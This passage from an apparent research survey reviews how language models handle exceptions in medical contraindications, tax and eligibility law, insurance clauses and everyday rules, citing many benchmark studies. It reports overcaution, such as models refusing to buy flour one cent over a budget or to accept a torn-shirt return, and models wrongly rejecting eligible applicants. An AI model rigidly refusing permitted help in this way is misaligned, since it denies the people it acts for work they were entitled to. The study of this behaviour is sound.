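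Other tests suggest that the format is not the whole explanation. In *MedGuardBench* (2026), models judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient, with no "None of the above" option. The best models trained for this task missed about 2–4% of unsafe prescriptions but wrongly flagged 7–12% of safe ones. Their training may have caused some of these false alarms, since *MedGuardBench* notes that its simple synthetic patient profiles encourage models to treat any patient detail as a sign of risk.

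A fairer test would ask which of the drugs the man can take at the usual dose, because withdrawing the warning would then add a named drug to the correct answer. Dropping the options altogether causes a different problem, since models can be much less accurate without them. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models averaged 82.3% accuracy on 2,576 medical questions with options and 50.9% without them.

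A cautious clinician might also dispute some of the expected answers. The question about the man with back pain covers four drugs, but the rule behind it covers only tramadol. A doctor might also start him on less codeine, because the kidneys clear its active breakdown products, and the question's wording implies that at least one of the drugs needs a lower dose. Lingshu-32B's answer is still wrong, because the rule gives an explicit threshold for tramadol. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their cases leave out uncertainty, patient preferences and local guidance. Giving the same questions to pharmacists would show how much of the gap reflects ordinary professional caution.

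### Sticking to a diagnosis

Models can also keep a diagnosis after the evidence for it has changed. Psychologists call this reuse of a familiar solution the Einstellung effect. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *MedEinst* with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They started from cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable and had a language model rewrite the decisive findings to point to the second diagnosis, leaving the rest of the patient's story unchanged. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid.

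The main score covers only pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly:

bias trap rate = altered cases given the original diagnosis ÷ original cases diagnosed correctly

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly and had a bias trap rate of 51.9%. At those rates, it would get 543 originals right out of 1,000 pairs. In the altered versions of those 543 cases, it would repeat the old diagnosis in 282, give the right new one in 158, and give some other wrong diagnosis in 103. Its pair accuracy was therefore about 16%, the highest of the 15 models that Chen and colleagues tested without extra software around them.

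Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to the error because they have learned the common patterns too well. Their measure gives only weak support for this, because a weak model can be wrong in many ways and so is less likely to repeat the original diagnosis. Llama3-Med42-8B had a bias trap rate of 44.0%, lower than GPT-5's, but it diagnosed only 6.5% of the original cases and 1.2% of the pairs correctly.

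The test also has no cases in which an unimportant detail changes and the diagnosis should stay the same. A model that changed its diagnosis after any edit would therefore avoid the trap without weighing the evidence.

Checking the evidence for each candidate diagnosis helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues built a system around Qwen3-32B that looked for missing or conflicting findings and drew on worked examples from similar cases. Pair accuracy rose from 11.9% to 24.2%, but the bias trap rate was still 33.8%.

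### Finding the trigger in a patient's record

In MedPIC-Bench, the deciding fact is in a short description of the patient, but in practice a doctor may have to infer it from a laboratory result. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 questions from hospital records to test this kind of inference in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*. The relevant condition appears in laboratory values or radiology reports, and the question may ask whether a drug is contraindicated for it.

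A model could do well on such questions by guessing that generally dangerous drugs are the contraindicated ones. To limit such shortcuts, Du and colleagues matched drugs within the same patient's record, so that the patient's overall health could not reveal the answer. They also checked the results on a subset in which each drug appeared in some questions with the answer yes and others with the answer no.

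They gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B different amounts of information. The table shows its balanced accuracy:

| Information supplied | All questions | Contraindications found in reports | Contraindications found in laboratory values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional record only | 50.1% | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| Plus laboratory values, reports and images | 49.8% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Plus known facts about the drugs | 53.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
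| Plus both | 65.1% | 75.1% | 63.6% |

The model needed both the rule and the trigger, but it made many errors even when it had them. It did worse with laboratory values than with reports, perhaps because it had to translate a number into a condition before applying the rule.

A second task shows how a model can score well while ignoring the patient. The model is given five drugs that a patient received and must choose the one with a particular link to the patient's condition. GraphCare, an older method that Du and colleagues adapted and trained for this task, chose correctly 60.9% of the time with the patient's information and 64.5% without it. On the questions where a drug's general characteristics pointed to the wrong answer, GraphCare scored 37.5% with the patient's information, compared with 58.2% for Du and colleagues' own method.

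The answer key comes from PrimeKG, a medical database, and may be wrong for some patients. In 29.9% of 28,582 intensive-care stays, laboratory results showed a condition missing from the coded diagnoses, and the patient was taking a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for it. Some of these prescriptions may have been mistakes, but intensive-care doctors also accept known risks when the alternatives are worse. Du and colleagues caution that a link in PrimeKG doesn't establish that an answer is clinically correct.

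Models can also overlook a trigger that the record states outright. In *RxEval* (2026), two Gemini Flash models chose a drug from the patient's allergy list in 137 questions. When the list was repeated at the end of the prompt, 117 of these errors disappeared. The models could evidently take an allergy into account, but had not done so when it appeared only earlier in a long prompt. Some of the errors might also have disappeared on a rerun without the repeated list, so the repetition itself probably corrected somewhat fewer than 117.

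### Warnings the models don't know

MedPIC-Bench mostly shows models extending warnings too far, but models also lack many warnings. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared what published text contains about 574 drugs. Wikipedia included 20.3% of the approved uses they sampled but only 9.8% of the contraindications. Summaries of medical research had a similar imbalance, while official American drug labels included both about equally often.

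Rayeed and colleagues then asked five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 to pick the right disease from five options, so guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on approved uses rose from 31.5% for the smallest model to 49.8% for the largest, but accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size.

This fits the idea that models learn facts that appear often in their training text, but frequency is not the only factor. Among the facts that Wikipedia contains, the largest model got 84.2% of the uses and 40.0% of the contraindications right. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses at the start and put its warnings in long lists. They had no access to the models' training data, so the link between published text and model accuracy is only a correlation.

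A model that knows few contraindications may recommend drugs too freely. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, asked models to choose drugs for real hospital patients. GPT-4 recommended 86 drugs per patient on average, while doctors had prescribed 23. Llama 3 recommended 151, nearly every drug on the list. These are old models, and the long list may have led them to choose too many.

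Some models decline to answer direct questions about contraindications instead of guessing. When Rayeed and colleagues added the option "Not enough information to tell", Granite 3.1 8B chose it for 67.5% of the contraindication questions and 12.7% of the questions about uses. OLMo 2 7B rarely chose it and got 64.0% of the contraindication questions wrong.

Supplying the missing fact helps in either case. When a passage in the prompt named the disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on uses. In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the official Korean rules on age, pregnancy and drug combinations. Its accuracy rose from 49–57% to 87–94%.

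Cancer treatment has a similar exception, because some mutations make a tumour resistant to a drug that would otherwise be a good choice. In *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), models endorsed a drug despite such a mutation in 21.8% of cases. The study had no clinicians' answers for comparison, and doctors would not use some of the drugs for those cancers even without the mutation.

### Evidence from real prescribing

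*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the records of 277 patients in the north-west of England. The model reviewed each patient's medicines, and an experienced clinician judged its findings. It flagged all 206 patients whose medicines needed attention, but also 12 of the 71 whose medicines did not. It was completely right about both the problems and what to do for 130 patients (46.9%).

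Only 25 of the 178 failures that Normand and colleagues counted were factual mistakes. Another 49 came from applying standard guidance without adjusting it to the patient. For example, a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure and kidney disease had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model followed the default treatment and recommended restarting all of them, without treating her frailty as an exception. The clinician judged this inappropriate for someone in her condition.

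The model also raised false alarms about normal practice. One patient took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of the blood-pressure drug ramipril, and the model recommended stopping the smaller one as a duplicate. The intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a hospital system that made a similar error, flagging salt solution as unsuitable because the package insert does not list its routine uses, such as dissolving drugs and flushing tubes.

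Normand and colleagues' results probably overstate the model's performance, because the clinician saw its conclusions before judging each case. In repeated runs, patients the model had not flagged the first time stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. At that rate, it would correctly clear about 45 of the 71 patients with no problem, compared with the 59 it cleared in the study. The sample deliberately included many complicated patients, and the model had no free-text notes, which might have explained why a doctor had stopped a drug.

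The clinician also estimated what would happen if someone followed the model's advice without checking it. Of the 178 failures, 48.3% would cause no harm, 43.5% would cause mild harm, and 7.5% would cause moderate harm. One failure, the advice to stop a heart-rhythm drug abruptly, could cause severe harm.

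## Legal carve-outs and tax exceptions

Statutes and contracts often attach several exceptions to one rule, whereas most of the drug warnings in Hou and colleagues' test depend on a single fact about the patient. In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) write that sections of the American tax code usually state a general case and then list its exceptions. One provision they quote raises a deduction from $600 to $750 for people who are not married, but surviving spouses still get $600. This is an exception chain of the form "A unless B, unless C".

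### One chain, case by case

Simpson and colleagues gave Claude an invented spacecraft law with a similar chain of exceptions. Crew members must prove their flight readiness with 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, unless they are 60 or over, unless the mission is orbital. The table compares the correct reading with three mistaken ones.

| 60 or over? | Orbital? | Proof required? | If the reader ignores both exceptions | If the reader stops at the age exemption | If the reader takes both clauses as exemptions |
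|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Yes | No | No | **Yes** | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | **No** |

The entries in bold are wrong. A reader who ignores both exceptions and a reader who stops at the first one each get three of the four cases right, so we can tell them apart only by which case they get wrong. In the second row, the orbital clause has no effect because a younger crew member has no exemption for it to cancel.

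Taking both clauses as exemptions is an understandable mistake. "Required unless B, unless C" does not show whether C limits B or offers a second way out, and the spacecraft law contains both kinds of clause. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission. If A means having the hours and the licence, B being 60 or over, C an orbital mission and D having 1,000 hours, an applicant passes this requirement when

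A or D or (B and not C)

A 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence passes because of D. A 60-year-old with a licence and 999 hours who applies for an orbital mission loses the age exemption and is one hour short of D, but passes because of A. Computer scientists have translated legislation into formulas like this one since at least 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and others wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program.

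Chains in commercial contracts can be longer. Simpson and colleagues wrote an insurance policy for building projects, modelled on clauses from the London market. It never pays to repair a defective part, but it covers damage that the part's failure causes to other property. It then excludes damage that builders do to reach the part, restores that cover for large projects, withdraws it again for design defects, and restores it once more for the largest projects. Suppose that builders damage sound property to reach a part, and that the damage also counts as a result of the part's failure:

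| Project value | Origin of the defect | Covered? | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| £99 million | Workmanship | No | Access damage excluded |
| £100 million | Workmanship | Yes | Access damage restored from £100 million |
| £200 million | Design | No | Design defects excluded again |
| £500 million | Design | Yes | Design limit lifted from £500 million |

A model that loses track at any level gives the opposite answer for the case which that level decides.

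### The eligibility study

Simpson and colleagues tested such chains with 225 scenarios in four sections. Two sections use real British citizenship rules, on the Life in the UK test (56 scenarios) and proof of English (43). The other two use the spacecraft law (68) and the insurance policy (58). Each model received the rules and a list of facts, such as the applicant's age and flight hours. It decided each case three times, and the majority answer counted.

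Most models did well on the British rules, which offer several ways to qualify but no nested exceptions. On proof of English, four of the five models tested got at least 42 of the 43 scenarios right, but GPT-5-nano, the cheapest, got only 21. Every model tested on the Life in the UK section scored 100%, but a program that always answered "eligible" would score 95%. An applicant qualifies by passing the test, by being under 18 or at least 65, or through a medical exemption or official discretion. Simpson and colleagues combined three yes-or-no facts with seven ages, and only three of the 56 combinations fail.

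The spacecraft law was harder. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got all 68 scenarios right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 62, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 and GPT-5-mini got 51. All the errors were wrongful rejections. Simpson and colleagues then tested Opus ten more times on each of the seven scenarios it had failed, and it got none of the 70 attempts right. If the model had a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of 70 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 4.2%. Taking the majority answer from several attempts would therefore not have helped.

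Most of the failures that Simpson and colleagues show involve the exemption for 1,000 flight hours. They infer that the models treated it as an exemption for older people, since Opus and Sonnet rejected the 59-year-old every time. But Opus also rejected the 60-year-old who had a licence and enough hours. That error is not a missed exemption, because the applicant met the ordinary requirement. The model may have found that the age exemption did not apply and not checked the ordinary requirement.

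The rule engine sold by the authors' company, Aethis, had the highest score in the study, 225 out of 225, but the answer key consists of the same formal rules that the engine runs. The score therefore shows only that the engine follows its rules consistently, not that those rules match the law. The scenarios also list the facts, so neither the engine nor the models had to extract them from a letter or an interview.

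### What the stronger prompt changed

Telling Opus to check each exemption separately cut its wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. Some went to applicants with 499 flight hours or an expired medical certificate. These are false exceptions, because no exemption covered the applicant. Others went to older applicants for orbital missions, because the model overlooked the clause that cancels the age exemption. These count as missed exceptions when each error is labelled by the clause that should have decided the case. The prompt was meant to fix missed exceptions, but it caused new ones in which the model missed an exception to an exemption.

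The prompt made Opus worse at telling eligible applicants from ineligible ones, and a lower threshold for granting exemptions cannot account for this result. If the model had only become more lenient, it should have corrected nearly all seven wrongful rejections before it approved 20 ineligible people. Its sensitivity to the difference between the groups, calculated with the standard correction for perfect scores, falls no matter how the 68 scenarios divide between eligible and ineligible applicants.

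GPT-5.4 did much better with the same prompt, getting one scenario wrong. Simpson and colleagues systematically tested only this strengthened prompt. They have announced tests of three others, which use worked examples, self-criticism and a separate decision on each exemption, but had not run them by July 2026.

### Different results under the same model name

In April 2026, Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests with the same prompt and model names:

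| Model | Section | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |

The April insurance test included 16 new scenarios. Sonnet's small decline and GPT-5.4's small gain could be chance, but Opus's improvement could not be, because it now passed at least six scenarios that it had failed ten times out of ten. Simpson and colleagues conclude that Opus had changed, and report that no one announced a new version.

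Different test software is another possible explanation, since the April results came from a separate replication script and the study had had software errors before. An early version scored GPT-5.3 at 27% on 11 insurance scenarios, but the software had cut off some answers and counted them as wrong. The corrected score was 64%. Simpson and colleagues also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 got only seven of those 11 scenarios right when it reasoned less. A new run gave 11 out of 11, and none of their published scripts reproduced the original figure.

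A rule engine does not change unless someone edits its rules, which Simpson and colleagues present as its main advantage. But a language model writes those rules from the legal text, so a silent change in the model can still introduce errors when someone updates the rules. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on test cases written by legal experts to catch the errors.

When the leading models reached 100% on the original insurance scenarios, Simpson and colleagues added 20 harder ones. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting, which uses no reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. One of Opus 4.7's errors was on a scenario with a project value of £499 million.

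These three failed the same scenario. Builders on a £200 million project had damaged sound property to reach a defect, but the damage did not result from a failure. According to the answer key, the claim fails before the clause for large projects becomes relevant. Simpson, who is not a lawyer, wrote the key, and no insurance professional checked it. The shared answer may be a mistake, or the policy may be less clear than the key implies.

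### A check on outside tasks

Simpson and colleagues also used nine tasks from *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. They chose three because those tasks suit a rule engine: deciding whether evidence is hearsay, whether a court has jurisdiction over a person, and whether a loan contract contains a certain protective clause. A random draw supplied the other six. For the engine's entry, Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rule. The models on their own did both. The totals below add up the results for the individual tasks:

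| | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9% | 59.5% |

The engine's lead over the two Claude models is largest on the three chosen tasks. These tasks provide the weakest evidence because Simpson and colleagues saw the test cases while adjusting the engine's instructions. On the random tasks, the lead is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.053 for Opus and 0.24 for Sonnet).

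GPT-5.4's low score on the random tasks was mostly due to the prompt. In one task, the model had to decide whether a contract clause was a promise not to sue, and it answered "yes" for 304 of 308 clauses. When Simpson and colleagues removed the worked examples from the prompt, its accuracy on that task's test cases rose from 53.9% to 92.9%. The original score was therefore a poor measure of how well the model understood the rule.

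None of the nine scores measures exceptions separately. In most of the random tasks, the model decides whether a passage belongs to a category, such as clauses that fix damages in advance. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the engine's value than about how often models miss exceptions.

### Exceptions among other kinds of rule

*RuleWeaver* compares exceptions with five other ways of complicating a rule. It starts with 200 simple if-then rules extracted from government reports, how-to guides, commercial contracts and book summaries. A language model then complicated each rule in five rounds. It might add a requirement, reverse the meaning or, in the last round, add an exception. For example, the model added "except where the assignment is to an affiliate" to a rule about needing consent to transfer a contract.

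Each of the 96 questions tells a story of about 750 words and depends on five rules, which the model has to find in a pool of 200. The average scores of 11 models show how often they found and correctly applied rules with each complication:

| Complication | Rules found and correctly applied |
|---|---|
| A conflicting rule that takes priority | 42.7% |
| A condition that nothing may override | 40.6% |
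| Vaguer wording | 39.7% |
| An added requirement | 36.7% |
| A reversed meaning | 35.7% |
| An exception | 34.6% |

Exceptions had the lowest score, but only by about one point. They were the weakest type for six of the 11 models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on them than on any other type. The 34.6% score covers the whole rule, so it doesn't measure how often models handled exceptions correctly. A rule with an exception also includes four earlier complications, and a model that failed may never have found the rule in the pool or may have misapplied a different part.

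Average scores fell as questions required more dependent reasoning steps, from 68 out of 100 for two steps to 40 for three and 31 for four. The models earned 30.4% of the marks for handling exceptions and conflicts, but only 14.2% of those for carrying conclusions from one step to the next.

The models ran with reasoning turned off wherever the settings allowed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran with it set to low. The results may understate what these models can do, because Qwen3-32B missed far fewer exceptions with extended thinking in Sadhu and colleagues' default-rule conversations.

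A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, marked the answers. On samples from five models, its total marks had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.84 with human marks. Two human markers agreed more closely with each other, at 0.94 to 0.98. These checks cover total marks, so they don't show how reliably DeepSeek-V4-Flash assessed exceptions.

### Tax exceptions and arithmetic

Tax questions often require both applying exceptions and calculating, and a wrong amount alone does not show whether a model mishandled an exception or miscalculated. SARA, a test that Holzenberger and colleagues built from nine simplified sections of the American tax code, involves both. By their count, 50 sections or subsections contain an exception or a substitution such as "$750" for "$600", and 55 involve numerical reasoning.

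"A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering" (2020) includes two yes-or-no cases for each subsection of the tax law it covers, one where the subsection applies and one where it doesn't, for a total of 276. Another 100 cases require calculating how much tax someone owes. A handwritten logic program answered every question correctly. Language models from 2020 scored between 47% and 55% on the yes-or-no cases, where guessing gives 50%, and they did no worse without the text of the law. The paper reports accuracy on individual cases, though its pairs would also allow measuring how often a model gets both cases right.

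*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, a 2023 follow-up, left out the 100 tax calculations because GPT-3 handled large numbers badly. It reports results separately for yes-or-no cases with and without numbers, which helps isolate the effect of arithmetic, but each group still mixes exceptions with ordinary provisions.

Newer models do far better on the tax calculations. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six models on 91 of these calculations and accepted any answer within 10% of the right amount. The four models that reasoned before answering scored between 89% and 97%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered directly with a single number, scored 30% and 18%.

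A 10% scoring tolerance can hide a missed exception. If a model gives an unmarried taxpayer the $600 deduction instead of $750, it overstates taxable income by $150. Holzenberger and colleagues quote a bracket in which the tax is $3,315 plus 28% of income above $22,100. In that bracket, the model's answer is $42 too high, but the tolerance is at least $331, so the answer counts as correct.

Requiring the exact amount would catch this error, but it would also penalize every arithmetic slip. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) scored answers to the nearest dollar. GPT-5 got 76 of the 100 SARA calculations right, DeepSeek-R1 got 74 and o3 got 56.

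They also asked the models to translate the law and the facts into a program, which a computer then ran. This removes arithmetic errors, so the remaining errors should come from misreading the rules or the facts. o3's right answers rose from 56 to 75, with 15 wrong answers and 10 programs that failed to run. But GPT-5's right answers fell from 76 to 53, with 34 failed programs, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 74 to 38, with 52 failed programs. Because the models also had to write a working program, the method does not cleanly separate rule-reading from arithmetic. Accuracy was much higher when the models received an expert's program that already encoded the law and its exceptions, but they also received five solved cases, which may explain part of the gain.

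Jurayj and colleagues count errors and also estimate their cost. They charge an overpayment at its full amount. An underpayment costs 20% of the shortfall if the shortfall exceeds the larger of $5,000 and 10% of the tax due, and nothing otherwise. By this measure, missing a deduction costs at least five times as much per dollar as claiming one wrongly. The estimate leaves out consequences such as the time an audit takes.

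### Rules that models leave out

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 816 problems about airline baggage fees, NBA trades and income tax. For each problem, it measures the share of relevant rules that the model used and, separately, the share of those it applied correctly.

The rules that models left out most often were mostly ones that apply only in particular circumstances. In tax, the top five included education credits and the credit for children and other dependants. This fits the idea that models miss rarer provisions. But many of these rules add a step to the calculation without overriding another rule, so the result covers conditional rules in general and does not show how often models miss exceptions.

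Most baggage fees add up, but one rule overrides this default: a bag that is both too heavy and too large incurs only the higher of the two fees. A model added the $200 and $30 fees for such a bag and charged $230, when the correct charge was $200.

Models can make a different error with the basketball rules, which let teams exceed the league's salary limit through several exceptions, each for different circumstances. In one problem, a model used an exception that permits a first-year salary of about $12.8 million, although the team qualified only for one that permits about $8 million. The model correctly looked for an exception but chose the wrong one, an error that a test with yes-or-no answers can miss.

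Most failures on the tax problems did not come from overlooking rules. On the easiest level, o1-preview used every relevant rule but got only 72% of the final amounts right. On the hardest, it used 97.6% of the relevant rules and applied 91.4% of them correctly, but got only 19% of the amounts right, because one mistake makes the total wrong. Some mistakes were arithmetic errors, such as a multiplication that came out $20 too high. When Zhou and colleagues let the models write code for the calculations, accuracy improved considerably but remained far from perfect.

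According to the tax and baggage scores, no model used an irrelevant rule. This may be partly due to the method. A language model recorded each answer by filling in a template of the correct calculation, which had little room for irrelevant rules, so false exceptions could have gone unrecorded. The models also date from 2024, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes on the easiest tax problems.

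### When the facts conflict

Many tax exceptions depend on whether someone is married or how they file. Sadowski and Chudziak tested how models handle conflicts in those facts by adding a contradictory sentence to a case, such as one saying a couple files jointly when the case also says they file separately. The researchers instructed the models to give no amount if the facts did not settle the answer.

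The four accurate models declined to answer in at most 15% of these cases, and in 63% to 76% they gave the amount that was correct before the change. Yet the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked separately whether the facts were consistent.

Sadowski and Chudziak then blocked an answer whenever the separate check found a contradiction. Across all six models, this blocked 70% to 83% of the answers to contradictory cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most 5.1 points. That is a much better tradeoff than the stronger prompt gave Opus on the spacecraft law. A separate check might help less with exception chains, because spotting two incompatible sentences is probably easier than working out which exemption applies.

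### Caps and phase-outs

Some legal exceptions apply only in part. Suppose a tax credit of $2,000 shrinks by $50 for every $1,000 of income above $200,000. Someone earning $210,000 should get $1,500. A model that ignores this phase-out gives $2,000, and one that treats $200,000 as a cutoff gives nothing. These answers reflect different misunderstandings of the rule, but a model that understands it may still get the subtraction wrong.

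Neither the exact-dollar scores of Jurayj and colleagues nor the 10% scores of Sadowski and Chudziak distinguish these errors. Zhou and colleagues separate finding a rule from applying it, but their application score combines misunderstanding a phase-out with miscalculating it. *SteuerLLM* (2026) introduces a test made from German university tax examinations and divides the material into areas such as corporate tax and value-added tax, which does not isolate exceptions either.

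Bankruptcy law can be used to test partial exceptions without computing a whole tax bill. By default, creditors can seize a bankrupt person's property, but the law exempts some of it up to a limit. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) turns the federal exemption rules and those of five states into a program that generates cases and computes the answers.

One federal exemption protects up to $4,450 of a car's value, so a $6,000 car leaves $1,550 unprotected. The owner may be able to cover the rest under a second exemption, which can draw on an unused allowance from another. Some exemptions cannot be combined, and some states do not let residents use the federal list at all. To separate recognizing an exception from calculating its value, the program can generate questions only about which exemptions could cover each item, or also about the best way to divide the exemptions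 among the items.

The benchmark contains 9,765 cases. Servantez and colleagues found that 13 models were much less accurate when a case needed a longer chain of reasoning or contained misleading statements. They left out exemptions that depend on judgement, such as those for property that is "reasonably necessary", so that every question had one right answer. The scores therefore cover only exceptions with clear boundaries.

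## Exceptions that no rule mentions

Statutes and contracts state many of their exceptions, but people also expect exceptions that no rule mentions. A "No dogs" sign rarely mentions guide dogs, and a friend who asks for flour costing no more than $10 does not say what to do if it costs $10.01. To test whether models recognize such exceptions, researchers usually ask a group of people what they would do and count the most common answer as correct.

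*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early test of this kind, MoralExceptQA. Its 148 short scenarios concern three rules: waiting in line, leaving other people's property alone, and an invented summer camp's ban on "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool with a big splash. Of 86 people, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let a traveller skip the line for a flight that leaves in three hours. In one pool scenario, the camp bans cannonballs because the splashes would ruin children's artwork. When a small child would make a big splash but little noise, 32% of people would let her jump, even though the splash could still ruin the artwork.

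Most people favoured breaking the rule in 58 of the 148 scenarios. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave the majority's answer 64.4% of the time, while always answering "no" would score 60.8%. Nearly 99% of InstructGPT's errors came from sticking to the rule. Jin and colleagues then had the model consider the rule's purpose, and who would gain or lose if someone broke it, before it decided. Accuracy rose only to 66.1%. Their figures imply that the model missed about 58% of the exceptions, down from 90%, but wrongly allowed an exception in about 18% of the other scenarios, up from 1%. The questions made the model much more likely to approve breaking a rule, but there is little sign that it got better at judging when to do so. It did worst on the question about the rule's purpose, with 40% right compared with 37% for random guessing.

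### A cent over the limit

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) tests models as agents acting for someone else. It uses ten scenarios, each with a policy and six levels of violation. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and sets a limit of $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the level. The scenarios were given to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and to 303 Americans, each of whom saw one randomly chosen level of every scenario.

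| Situation | People who made the exception |
|---|---|
| The flour costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Someone has fainted beyond a red light, and there are no other cars | 83.3% |
| A family earns $151 a month, and the limit for immediate food stamps is $150 | 79.1% |
| A customer returns a shirt that arrived torn, and the shop accepts only shirts in their original condition | 72.7% |
| A pizza customer lives 10.01 miles away, and the delivery limit is 10 miles | 59.6% |
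| The pizza customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The models mostly refused to buy the flour, even when it cost one cent too much. They also refused to take back the torn shirt in the vast majority of cases. OpenAI's o1 reasoned that the shirt was not in its original condition, while people pointed out that the damage was not the customer's fault. People became stricter as the violation grew, but the models refused almost uniformly regardless of its size.

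OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. These counts do not measure mistakes, because they can include cases where a model gives the same answer as most people. For example, most people refused to deliver a pizza 25 miles away, but a model that always refuses still counts as different because 9.4% of people accepted.

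DiSorbo and colleagues also report the average distance between a model's refusal rate and people's, which has a similar problem. If a share *h* of people refuse, a model that always gives the majority's answer is still at a distance of

min(*h*, 1 − *h*)

A model that always refuses differs from people by 40 points on the customer 10.01 miles away. The one-cent case is much clearer, since the same model differs from people by 92 points and gives the answer that only a minority of them give.

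### Attempts to make models more flexible

DiSorbo and colleagues told four models to reason according to an ethical theory, judging by consequences, duty or character. This barely reduced the refusals. GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour under all three theories and changed only its justification. It predicted that the friend might be upset about the extra cent when judging by consequences, and called the purchase a minor breach of integrity when judging by character.

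Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly, cutting GPT-4o-mini's average distance from people from 45.3 to 40.6 points. The number of combinations with a significant difference also fell from 60 to 51, but this is weaker evidence. The researchers collected only ten answers per combination with reasoning, compared with 1,000 without it, and smaller samples make real differences harder to detect.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained copies of two models on the survey responses, using either the yes-or-no answers alone or the answers with people's short explanations. They also tested copies trained on explanations from one scenario on the other nine. The table gives the average distance from people in percentage points:

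| | Before training | Yes-or-no answers | Explanations | Explanations, tested on new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

After training on explanations, GPT-4o nearly always bought the flour, arguing in one answer that "One cent is not going to break the bank". The models also improved on new scenarios, which suggests that they learned something more general than the right answer about flour. To test whether the models had only learned to refuse less often, DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the six levels of violation. The trained models matched people better with the levels in their true order than in any other, so their answers depended on how serious the violation was.

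DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical, but their results support this only for GPT-4o. Gemini did slightly better with yes-or-no answers. The comparison for GPT-4o is also uneven, because OpenAI's platform rejected much of the training data. The yes-or-no results cover four scenarios with 303 responses each, while the results with explanations cover five with 50 each.

Part of the gain may come from different randomness settings. The untrained models mostly ran with randomness turned off, so they tended to repeat one answer, while the trained models ran with the usual randomness and could come closer to matching a split among people. When randomness was turned off for the trained models too, they generally gave the same answer every time within a combination, but they remained much more lenient than the untrained ones.

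A more specific prompt may achieve some of this without training. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, told GPT-4o to identify the user's goal, decide whether the rule was a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and weigh the results of following and breaking it. GPT-4o then gave the expected answer in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 with a plain prompt and 15 when told to think step by step. The test was small, and Khan wrote the answer key. In the remaining scenario, a user asks a home assistant to turn off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. The expected answer was to comply, but GPT-4o refused, and Khan then argued that refusing was better.

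### Exceptions that professional codes spell out

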